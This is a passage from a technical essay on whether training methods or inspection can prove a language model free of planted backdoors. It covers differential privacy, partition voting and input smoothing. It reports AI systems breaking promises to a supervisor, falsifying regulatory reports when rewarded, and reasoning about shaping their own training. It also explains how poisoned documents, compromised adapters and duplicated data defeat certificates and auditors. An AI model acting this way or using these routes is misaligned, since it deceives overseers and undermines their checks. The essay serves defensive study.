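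The missing experiment is to repeat the 250-document attack on models trained with DP-SGD at several values of epsilon, then let attackers adapt the documents. If the backdoor failed in every test, developers would have a practical reason to use private training on untrusted text, though still no certificate. The main obstacle is probably computing power, since private pretraining needs far more of it than ordinary pretraining to produce a model of the same quality.

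### Rare facts

If a developer did find settings that provably stop 250 documents from planting a trigger, the proof would work by limiting how much any 250 documents can raise the probability of any outcome. That covers the model writing gibberish after a certain phrase, but also the model correctly stating where an obscure poet was born. The limit applies even if the documents are honest. If the poet's birthplace appears in only 250 documents and can't be inferred from the rest of the training data, the proof also limits the chance that the model learns it. A fact that can be inferred from more common knowledge has a higher probability even without those documents, so the model may still get it right.

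*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* measures this effect with invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. The researchers trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over data in which each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least one half. Without noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none. A version of GPT-2 that started from random weights, as in pretraining, did even worse.

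Here too, the observed effect is much stronger than the proved one. At ε = 13, group privacy allows 60 copies to multiply a probability by e^780, which is effectively no limit, yet the model learned nothing from them. The protection DP-SGD gives beyond its guarantee therefore also has a drawback, since it blocks true facts as well as poisoned text. The exact thresholds probably would not carry over to a large model, because the experiment used batches of 64 examples, far smaller than VaultGemma's, and private training works much better with large batches.

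Larger models show the same cost in a more realistic task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics and had another model check each claim against the real article. For topics in AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before any fine-tuning, the figure was 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model had learned essentially nothing that improved its accuracy. Nor did it fall silent about what it had missed. Both private versions described AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, as a shooter video game. (The ordinary version was wrong too, and said it generated molecular structures.)

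VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 on standard benchmarks, and it also did worse on recent science topics. There, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2, released before any of the articles on those topics existed, scored 39.1%.

A middle setting might block backdoors but let facts through, because a triggered behaviour may be harder to learn than a single fact. Without noise, GPT-2 learned a fact from 15 appearances in total, whereas a backdoor in pretraining took more than 100 documents. These figures come from very different models, though, and nobody seems to have measured both thresholds on the same one. The attacker also has an advantage, because poisoned documents can repeat a pattern in its most learnable form as often as the attacker can get them into the data, while an obscure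 fact may appear a few times in different words.

A more promising way to preserve rare facts is to treat trusted and untrusted text differently. In the GPT-J experiments, private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage facts that the model had learned in ordinary pretraining. A developer could therefore train normally on vetted sources first, then use DP-SGD for text that outsiders can edit. The bound would cover poisoned examples in the second stage, and the model could still learn rare facts from the first. But someone would have to vet enough text to pretrain a capable model, and the bound would not cover any poisoned text they missed. A true fact that appears only on a handful of unvetted web pages would still be lost, because the training procedure cannot distinguish it from a trigger.

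## Do data partitioning and input noise give stronger certificates?

Private training gives weak protection against groups of poisoned examples. Every example can influence the whole model, so each additional poisoned example multiplies the group-privacy bound. Partitioning avoids this by training many models on separate parts of the data, so that each example influences only one of them. Input noise instead limits how much a small change to the prompt, such as a trigger, can change the answer.

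### Voting across shards

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into shards that share no examples and trains a separate classifier on each. For each input, the method returns the label with the most classifier votes. PATE, which resisted backdoors best with its noise switched off, divides the data similarly.

The certificate comes from counting votes. Adding or removing one training example changes one shard, so it changes at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, k additions or removals cannot change the result.

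Suppose there are 500 shards, and 400 classifiers vote for one label and 60 for the next. Each change can move one vote from the first label to the second, which reduces the lead of 340 by two, so the answer withstands 169 changes. After 170, both labels could have 230 votes, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the result. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may land in a different shard. The same vote therefore withstands only 84 edits.

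The proof requires the software to assign each example to a shard with a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example's content. If the software dealt out examples in order, one insertion could move all the later examples into different shards. The proof also requires an unchanged shard to always produce the same classifier. To make training repeatable in this way, Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each shard before training and fix the random seed.

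Hashing by content also helps with duplicates. VaultGemma's guarantee counts every repeated sequence separately, but hashing would put seven identical copies of a poisoned document in the same shard, where they would affect one vote. Copies with small differences could still end up in different shards.

For this certificate, the developer counts the votes of the models actually trained, some of which may be poisoned. If the lead is large enough, every training set within k changes gives the same answer, including the clean one. The certificate therefore doesn't require clean data, and it has no epsilon, delta or baseline probability to estimate.

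The strength of the certificate depends on how much data each classifier needs. Levine and Feizi certified the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions on handwritten digits, but only 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. A classifier can learn digits from a small shard, but on harder tasks small shards produce poor classifiers that disagree with one another, so the developer has to use fewer, larger shards.

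This may be a limit on any defence, not just voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any learning method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when each shard uses the most data-efficient learner. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) suggests a practical way to choose the number of shards, which is to divide the dataset size by the number of examples needed to learn the task.

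Wang and Feizi also measured computing time on 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs. They made each network narrower as the number of shards grew, so training 16 classifiers took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width network. Classifying the 50,000 test images took 119 seconds with the 16 classifiers and 15 seconds with the single network. Even a unanimous vote of 16 classifiers certifies only seven changes.

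### One answer at a time

A vote certifies one answer to one input. It can't show that a whole system is free of backdoors, because some inputs will split the vote. But nobody has to guess the trigger. When a prompt containing "Quartz ledger:" arrives, the system counts the votes on that prompt and can withhold the answer if the lead is too small. This works even if the attacker chose the trigger after studying the finished models. The counting argument holds for every input at once, so it doesn't require adding up small probabilities over a list of possible triggers.

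The vote certifies that clean training data would have produced the same answer to the same input, trigger included. Wang and Feizi therefore say that the method covers backdoors only if the trigger would fail without any poisoned data. Even in an unpoisoned model, the word "tomatoes" could change the verdict on a film review. If most of the models trained on clean shards had that weakness, the vote would certify the wrong verdict by a comfortable margin.

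Voting also suppresses rare facts, as private training does. If a fact appears in only 100 documents, at most 100 of 500 models can learn it, and the other 400 will usually outvote them.

### Certifying generated text

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, while a language model writes token by token and can produce an enormous number of different texts. Each token depends on the earlier ones. If an attacker changes the first word of a reply, the votes on the later words no longer apply, because the models cast them after a different first word.

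Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, deal with this by having all the models vote on each token in turn. The winning token is added to the text and every model continues from there, so a passage is only as secure as its least secure token.

They call a reply stable if the attacker cannot change any token in it, and valid if the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Changing the first word of a reply about cleaning a kitchen counter from "You" to "To" is harmless, while adding advice to mix bleach with ammonia could kill someone, but stability treats both changes as failures.

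Validity can withstand far more poisoning than stability. Suppose 250 of 500 models vote for "You", 240 for "To" and 10 for a harmful token. "You" leads by 10, so stability withstands only four changed votes. The harmful token has to beat both harmless ones to win. After 156 changes it has at most 166 votes. The other two share at least 334, so at least one of them has 167 or more. Validity therefore withstands 156 changes. Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, does this calculation for any number of competing tokens.

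Their largest experiment certified tool calls, the commands an AI agent uses to operate other software. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on each shard. They counted every valid call other than the one the system chose as harmful. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause one of those other calls, which is close to the maximum that can be certified with 500 shards.

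The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A third of its calls were wrong even without an attack, and a wrong call with a large lead still gets a certificate. Running all 500 models in sequence on one GPU raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150. With enough GPUs to run them in parallel, it would return to 0.3 seconds. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the computation for the earlier layers. This was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

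The certificates were much smaller for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. These experiments used only 20 shards, so no stability certificate could exceed nine or ten changes. The table shows how often ordinary voting could certify the first token of a reply, and the average number of tokens that could be certified from the beginning.

| Model | First token, 1 change | First token, 9 changes | Tokens, 1 change | Tokens, 9 changes |
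|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.14 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.75 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.30 | 0.45 |

A run-off between the leading tokens raised the first-token figures for nine changes to between 42% and 62%. Validity lasted longer, with an attacker unable to steer the model along a given harmful reply for an average of 20 to 25 tokens with one change, and eight or nine tokens with nine changes. Ghitu and Wicker also report more than 21 tokens at nine changes, but that figure assumes the attacker has to spread the changes over a batch of 100 prompts, so it gives little assurance against an attacker who targets a single prompt.

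A validity certificate also needs a list of outputs to rule out. The developer can write this list for tool calls because the agent has a fixed set of tools. Harmful advice can be worded in too many ways to list, and ruling out one wording leaves the others uncertified.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real backdoor by poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?" In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the 20-model vote. That much poisoning is far beyond what 20 shards can certify, so this protection is only experimental. Shorter training may explain part of the reduction, since each of the 20 models trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and so saw far fewer poisoned examples. Ghitu and Wicker still list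 triggered backdoors among the open problems.

### What pretraining on shards would take

Certifying a language model against the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues would take a unanimous vote of at least 501 models, each pretrained from scratch on its own shard of the data. The 13-billion-parameter model in that experiment trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 501 models would leave each with about 520 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model of only 26 million parameters. Splitting VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens the same way would give each model 26 billion, enough for about 1.3 billion parameters.

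A developer with that much data could therefore train 501 models, each slightly larger than VaultGemma, and certify unanimous answers against 250 added documents. VaultGemma's proved bound stops being useful at about ten sequences. Nobody appears to have built such a 501-model system. It would write roughly as well as a single model of 1.3 billion parameters, and its models would rarely agree on every token of an open-ended reply.

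In practice, such a system would probably resist many more than 250 poisoned documents. If it takes 250 documents to backdoor each model, an attacker would need about 63,000 to plant the behaviour in 251 of the 501 models. The attacker would also have to adjust the wording of each document until the hash function sent it to the right shard.

### The same starting point for every shard

Developers can avoid weak shard models by starting each one from the same pretrained model. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, measured the benefit with bagging, a method similar to partition voting that trains each classifier on a random sample of the data. They used STL10, a set of 5,000 labelled training photographs. With neural networks trained from scratch, accuracy was 55.9%, and the average certificate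 for correctly classified images covered 2.8 poisoned examples. When they instead trained a simple classifier on the output of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, accuracy rose to 97.9% and the average certificate to 68.8 examples.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the public internet. The certificate covers changes to the 5,000 photographs but not to those images. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that the encoder is clean. The tool-calling experiment has the same gap, since all 500 models are copies of OLMo-2, each trained on 100 further examples. If the original weights were compromised, all 500 copies could respond to the trigger, and the vote would then give the harmful call the largest possible certificate.

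### Noise on the input

Randomised smoothing applies the mathematics of differential privacy to inputs instead of training data. Two inputs are neighbours if they differ by a limited amount. The system makes many copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the share of each answer by much.

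For images with Gaussian noise, the calculation is the one behind the rough estimate for VaultGemma. Let p be the probability of the most common answer, and z the number of standard deviations that corresponds to p. Changing the image by a distance d can lower that probability to Φ(z − d/σ) at worst, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The answer therefore keeps its majority as long as

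d < σ · z

Here d is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the pixel values. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the model gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies. Then z is 2.33, and the certificate covers any change with d up to 0.58.

Borgnia and colleagues used a trigger patch of 4 by 4 pixels, or 48 colour values. If each value changes by 0.5, the distance is 3.46, about six times the certified limit. Certifying against that change at the same 99% agreement would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which would obscure the picture.

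When the trigger is small enough, smoothing works on a finished model and makes no assumption about the training data, unlike private training or partitioning. It therefore covers small triggers whether a developer or distributor planted them or they arose without anyone planting them. But smoothing compares one model's answers to two inputs, so it would certify a corrupted answer if poisoning had caused that answer both with and without the trigger.

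### Poisoned data and a changed input together

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input. The developer sees a poisoned model's answer to a triggered prompt, but wants to know what a clean model would have answered without the trigger. Partition voting addresses only the change to the training data, and smoothing addresses only the change to the input.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, a framework from May 2026, treats the training data and the input as one combined object, and training followed by noisy inference as one randomised procedure. The developer trains many models with DP-SGD, runs them on noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer.

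Let p1 be a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and p2 an upper limit on that of the runner-up. For a given kind of change i, such as 12 added training images, 8 removed ones and an input moved by 0.5, let δ_i(ε) be the smallest delta that the procedure satisfies at each epsilon. The answer cannot change if, for every kind of change allowed,

max_ε e^(−ε) · (p1 − δ_i(ε)) + max_ε e^(−ε) · (1 − p2 − δ_i(ε)) > 1

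This condition uses the differential privacy inequality twice. By that inequality, an outcome with probability p1 before the change has probability at least e^(−ε) · (p1 − δ) after it. The first term is this lower limit for the winner. The second is the lower limit for all answers except the runner-up combined, so 1 minus that term is the highest probability the runner-up can reach. The condition holds when the winner's lower limit is above the runner-up's upper limit. Each maximum uses the pair of epsilon and delta that gives the best limit.

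The framework also applies to partitioning. If R examples change and there are N shards, a randomly chosen shard is affected with probability at most R/N. Delta then becomes R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε), where δ_b is the delta of the input noise alone. If the input is unchanged, the condition reduces to p1 − p2 > 2R/N. This is a lead of more than 2R votes, the same condition that counting votes gives.

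The experiments fine-tuned an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet on two datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On both, the new analysis of DP-SGD certified more test images against poisoning than the older accounting method. The certificates weakened as training went on because every pass over the data adds to the privacy loss. The experiments also produced joint certificates for DP-SGD and partition voting, using 100 shards on CIFAR-10.

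The published settings for CIFAR-10 (a noise multiplier of 3, batches of 128 from 50,000 images, and eight passes over the data) give a rough estimate of how large these certificates are. In the bell-curve approximation, each poisoned image moves the outcome by about 0.048 standard deviations. If 1,000 trained models all gave the same answer, the 95% lower limit on p1 would be 0.997, which corresponds to 2.75 standard deviations. The certificate would then cover about 57 poisoned images with no change to the input. Shifts from poisoning and from input changes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 40 poisoned images, which account for 1.92 standard deviations, leave 1.97 for the input. With input noise of 0.25, that allows an input change of about 0.49, still far too little to cover the 4-by-4 patch.

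So even a good result needs about a thousand training runs, whereas partition voting needs one per shard. The certificate again does not cover the ImageNet weights.

The DP-SGD certificate that this work corrected comes from *Enhancing the Antidote*, a 2023 paper by Shijie Liu and colleagues. Their proof used a theorem that holds only if all r poisoned examples together shift the sum of clipped gradients by at most C. They can shift it by as much as rC, so with 20 poisoned examples the proof could understate the largest possible shift by a factor of 20. In the corrected version, the noise protects against r poisoned examples only as well as noise r times weaker would protect against one. Testing the trained models would not have revealed the error, because it was in the proof.

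### Noise for text

Words are discrete, so smoothing for text inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps tokens at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to models whose pretrained weights already contain a backdoor, and measures a trigger's size by the share of tokens it changes.

Randomising a whole prompt would destroy its meaning, so the system first searches for the part most likely to contain the trigger. It makes small edits to different segments and looks for the segments where an edit changes the model's output most. It then randomises these segments heavily and the rest lightly. The system also adds noise to the model's upper layers during fine-tuning, makes 20 noisy copies of the fine-tuned model, and combines their outputs by vote.

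On three text classification tasks, He and colleagues report certificates that cover changes to 29% to 37% of the tokens on average. Yet on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, real backdoor attacks still succeeded against the defence 19% to 45% of the time. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the strongest attack succeeded about a quarter of the time, and the defence gave a smaller improvement over no defence than it did on BERT-base.

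The assumptions behind the certificate may explain this. The proof assumes that the smoothed model agrees with a clean model on ordinary inputs, although the defender has no clean model to compare it with. It treats noise on the model's parameters as equivalent to noise on the training data, which the paper shows only approximately. It also assumes that the trigger lies inside the segment that the search picked out. If a trigger has m tokens and the system randomises each with probability ω, the certificate requires

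p − (1 − ω^m) > 0.5

where p is a lower limit on the probability of the winning answer. For a seven-token trigger, ω has to be above 90% even if p is 1. The system can randomise a short segment that heavily, but not a whole prompt, so the certificate fails if the search looks in the wrong place.

The reported numbers are hard to reconcile with a valid certificate. On film reviews, He and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 78.9% when an attacker may change 10% of the tokens. Under the strongest attack, the measured accuracy on triggered reviews was 73.3%, which is below the minimum the certificate should guarantee. The two figures can both be right only if that attack changed more than 10% of the tokens, or if the figures come from differently poisoned models.

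Even a sound certificate for text would cover only triggers that make a small difference to the prompt. In *Sleeper Agents*, changing the year from 2023 to 2024 alters a single token, but to cover that change the system would have to scramble the year in most copies of the prompt, and it could then not answer questions that depend on the year. A model could also work out the date from a software version or a news event mentioned anywhere in the prompt, and no small edit would remove all such clues. A trigger that is a topic is even harder to cover. If a model inserts security holes whenever it works on code for a power station, almost every line of the prompt is part of the trigger, so no small edit would remove it. Partition voting sets no limit on the size of a trigger, so it could still handle a topic, but only if the behaviour came from a few examples and the models trained on the shards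 did not share a compromised starting point.

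## Which hidden behaviours have no clean dataset to compare with?

Private training and partition voting both limit how much a model can differ from one trained without a few suspect examples. For some hidden behaviours this comparison is useless, because the model trained without those examples would have the behaviour too.

The two sides of the differential privacy inequality differ only in the dataset. Both use the same training procedure M, which includes everything else that shapes the model, such as the starting weights, the rule that scores the model's answers and the software the trainer actually runs. Removing the suspect examples won't make a behaviour less likely if it comes from one of these, or from so many examples that losing a few makes no difference.

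### Behaviour that much of the data teaches

Suppose m training examples all teach the same behaviour. Removing k of them leaves m − k that still teach it, so if m is large, the baseline p0 is close to 1 and the bound rules nothing out. A developer could instead compare with a dataset that lacks all m examples, but then the factor in the bound is e^(mε). If 1% of VaultGemma's sequences taught the behaviour, m would be about 127 million. With a baseline of one in a billion, the bound would be informative only if ε were below ln(10^9)/m, or about 0.00000016. VaultGemma's ε is about 12 million times larger, and even that level of privacy made the model a good deal less capable.

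A model's general attitudes could arise in this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that discussion of AI systems in pretraining text affects how the finished model behaves. If a model becomes more deceptive because millions of web pages describe deceptive machines, nobody has poisoned the data and no small set of pages is responsible. The paper proposes curating the pretraining text, which lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most four percentage points.

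### Behaviour that the reward teaches

A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its attempts) rewards and do that instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second behaviour reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, but they can behave differently when the grader is mistaken or absent. Reward-seeking can therefore act as a sleeper policy even though nobody planted it.

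To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader by fine-tuning each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required a file-editing tool, but the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

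The researchers applied this test to checkpoints (copies saved during training) from the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also widened between early and late checkpoints in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

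Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing invented documents. They set different authorities against one another over harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law grew during training. The results changed much less when two of those other authorities conflicted, so better absorption is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

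None of these checkpoints had gone through safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They implanted the beliefs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model in ordinary use would meet a condition that triggers the worse behaviour.

They didn't trace reward-seeking to particular training tasks either. But they argue that tracking the grader earns high scores in many different environments (the simulated workspaces in which a model attempts its tasks). If so, no small group of tasks is responsible, because removing any ten would leave thousands that reward the same behaviour. The grader is part of M, so it appears on both sides of the inequality. The useful comparison would be with a model trained under a different reward, and differential privacy doesn't limit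 how much those two models can differ.

### Models that reason about their own training

A model that understands how training works could also try to influence what it learns. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe early signs of this in Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In transcripts of standard behavioural tests, the model occasionally considered whether its outputs might become training data. It sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make it more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

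This shows that a current model can reason about its own training unprompted. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has a hidden goal, since the goals it was protecting appeared to match what its developers wanted. It also doesn't show that the reasoning ever changed the result of a training run, because the transcripts came from tests. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ends.

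Their best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning from reward-seeking and "metagaming", which is elaborate reasoning about tests and training. OpenAI observed metagaming by the end of its capabilities-focused training. In some scenarios the reasoning was so involved that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

If a model protected a hidden goal in this way, the important training examples would be the model's own attempts. A limit on what outsiders can contribute would not apply to those attempts. Removing one would achieve little, because the model would generate another like it.

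### One example in reinforcement learning

A privacy unit is easy to define for pretraining, because the text exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data during training. Changing one early attempt changes the model slightly, which changes the attempts it produces afterwards, so two runs that initially differ in one attempt may have no later attempts in common.

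A developer could instead treat each environment as the unit. At each step, the software would add up the gradients from all attempts in one environment, clip the total to the limit C, and add noise. The proof for DP-SGD allows each step to depend on the model from earlier steps, so it still holds when the model writes the attempts. The guarantee would limit what a supplier could achieve by tampering with one environment, however many attempts that environment produces.

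Modern training systems make differential privacy difficult to apply. The system described in *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an earlier Z.ai model, generates attempts separately from training to keep the processors busy. If an update uses whichever attempts have finished, quick tasks may enter batches sooner than slow ones, but the usual proof requires every unit to enter each batch with the same fixed probability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the later model was trained on attempts one at a time, without waiting for a whole batch, but private training needs large batches to average out the noise. Long records of attempts were also split into segments. If each segment is a unit, a single attempt would count several times, as a long document does in VaultGemma.

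The number of environments matters too. In an invented run with 100,000 environments, 1,000 of them in each batch, 5,000 steps and a noise multiplier of 1, each environment would enter about 50 batches, compared with about four for a VaultGemma sequence. An attacker would reach even odds with six or seven poisoned environments, by the same bell-curve approximation that gave about 130 poisoned sequences for VaultGemma. If one supplier built a thousand environments from a single template, an attacker who controlled that template would control far more than seven. The noise in the average gradient in this run, relative to the clipping limit, would also be about 840 times larger than VaultGemma's, so the model would learn much less.

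### Weights that someone else trained

Most developers download pretrained weights and fine-tune them. Even if they fine-tune with differential privacy, the downloaded weights are part of M. If those weights already contain a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, then p0, the chance of a backdoor after fine-tuning on clean data, is close to 1.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey such attacks in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and list persistence through later fine-tuning as one of the attackers' usual aims. An attacker doesn't need access to the victim's training data and can instead publish a compromised adapter, a small set of extra weights that users merge into their own model. In the survey's own tests, attacks that edit weights directly worked on earlier models but had less effect on modern open ones. A method for carrying a backdoor from one language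 to another, which other researchers had reported as nearly perfect in larger models, failed completely in models of one to four billion parameters. But defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

Private fine-tuning can even protect an inherited backdoor. The inequality works in both directions, so it also limits how much a few corrective examples can lower the backdoor's chance of surviving. Suppose the backdoor would survive 99% of fine-tuning runs. At ε = 2, adding one corrective example can't reduce that chance below about 13%, which is 99% divided by e^2. This floor is negligible with five or more examples, so it matters only to a developer who relies on fewer.

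### A trainer who doesn't follow the procedure

The guarantee also no longer holds if the trainer doesn't run DP-SGD as described. Noise and clipping make a model worse, so a company has a reason to cheat even if it has no interest in backdoors. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) lists the likely ways to cheat: skipping or weakening the clipping, adding less noise than declared, reusing noise or making it predictable, using larger batches than declared, and applying the privacy steps only some of the time.

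A trainer who can choose the randomness can cheat while following the training procedure exactly. The guarantee limits the probability that a single run, with randomly drawn noise, produces a backdoor. For seven poisoned sequences, VaultGemma's limit is 0.12%. If the true probability were that high, a trainer who repeated the run 1,000 times would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one backdoored model, and could then publish that one. This many repeats would be far too expensive for pretraining, but might not be for a small fine-tuning run.

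*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a dishonest training service can evade privacy auditors who submit datasets and inspect the models that come back. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The service looks for a valid signature in a particular part of the dataset. If it finds one, it trains without privacy or hands over the data. Otherwise it trains privately. An auditor without the key can't produce a valid signature, so the service passes every test the auditor can run. The proof adapts earlier work on undetectable backdoors in models and assumes only that secure signatures exist.

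### Proofs of private training

Bell and colleagues conclude that someone has to check the training itself, because testing the results isn't enough. Cryptography can do this without exposing the data. The trainer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the training data without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof then lets a checker confirm that a statement about the data is true without seeing the data. For DP-SGD, the trainer would prove at each step that the gradients came from the committed data, that the software clipped them, and that the noise came from a source the trainer couldn't control. Most of VaultGemma's protection comes from random sampling, so a proof for such a model would also have to show that the software chose each batch at random.

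These proofs take a lot of computation. An earlier method took about 100 hours to verify private training of logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, at the scale of the MNIST handwritten digits. Bell and colleagues cut this to three hours on a laptop with a training method that is easier to check. Their method solves a short series of problems and adds noise to each solution. Confirming that a solution is nearly the best one takes less work than finding it. For a dataset of 60,000 images, the checker verifies 60,000 gradients and 16 rounds of noise.

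The method works only for convex problems, in which every local minimum of the error is also the lowest point overall, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. A direct proof for VaultGemma would have to cover about 52 billion clipped gradients, each with a billion entries. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes recent systems that combine proofs across many training steps as essential for getting beyond toy examples. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* instead relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can produce evidence of which code they ran. That should take much less computation, but users have to trust the hardware's maker.

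A practical proof would prevent a trainer from skipping the noise or predicting it. If the proof also included a commitment to the final weights, users could check that nobody had edited or swapped the model after training. The trainer could still discard finished runs until a suitable one came up, so a certificate would also need to record how many runs the trainer had started.

The trainer would still choose the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a trainer can use this choice to attack certificates of accuracy, fairness and differential privacy. The trainer prepares the training data and then trains on it honestly, so every step of the proof is valid. In one attack, the certified model scored over 99% on the auditor's test set and under 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine certification schemes reviewed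 were at least partly vulnerable.

Their attack on differential privacy is the simplest. The trainer copies the target records many times before training starts. The certificate's epsilon is correct for each copy, but only the much weaker group guarantee covers the person whose records were copied. A trainer could plant a backdoor the same way, by including thousands of copies of a poisoned document, and still obtain a valid proof of private training at ε = 2. *Sleeper Agents* could have used this method too.

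Luck and colleagues' remedy is to test the committed model on fresh data that the trainer could not have seen. They prove that this works for properties that show up in that data, such as accuracy, but a secret trigger would almost never occur in it.

### Outside poisoning of an honest fine-tuning run

Proponents of the privacy approach can reply that nobody designed it for dishonest trainers or badly chosen rewards. Luck and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning, where the company is the defender, from their own setting, where the company is the attacker. When an outsider contributes a little data to a small, honestly run training stage, the model trained without that data is the right comparison.

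Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on conversations from 50,000 customers and worries that a few of them want to plant a trigger. It treats each customer's entire contribution as one privacy unit and trains with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, so a customer who submits 250 poisoned conversations still counts as one unit. The company is protecting itself, so it has no reason to cheat and needs no cryptographic proof. The run is also small enough to repeat. If the company trains 1,000 models on data from staff it trusts and none of them responds to a given trigger, the 95% upper limit on p0 for runs of that kind is about 0.003. If the customers' honest conversations don't raise this baseline, three colluding customers have at most about a 6% chance of planting that trigger.

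That certificate is useful but not strong. It weakens by a factor of e with each extra account an attacker opens, and it covers only a trigger fixed in advance. The 1,000 test models also wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the downloaded weights they all started from, unless the company happened to try the backdoor's trigger.

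## Can inspecting a finished model prove that a trigger is absent?

A company that downloads pretrained weights can at least examine them. The weights determine how the model responds to every prompt, so they contain all the information needed to find out whether the model has a trigger. The difficulty is finding out in a reasonable time.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) examines that difficulty for a simple trigger, a patch of fixed pixel values that makes an image classifier give one chosen answer whatever the rest of the picture contains. The inspector has to decide whether any patch works on every image. Checking even one patch means ruling out every image on which it might fail, whereas in many hard problems a proposed solution is easy to check. The paper proves that the inspector's problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem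 that asks whether some choice works in every case. An efficient program that solved it for every network would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

This is a worst-case result, so some networks must be hard to check, but the ones people train might be easy. Cryptography gives a stronger result, because it lets an attacker produce hard cases on purpose.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

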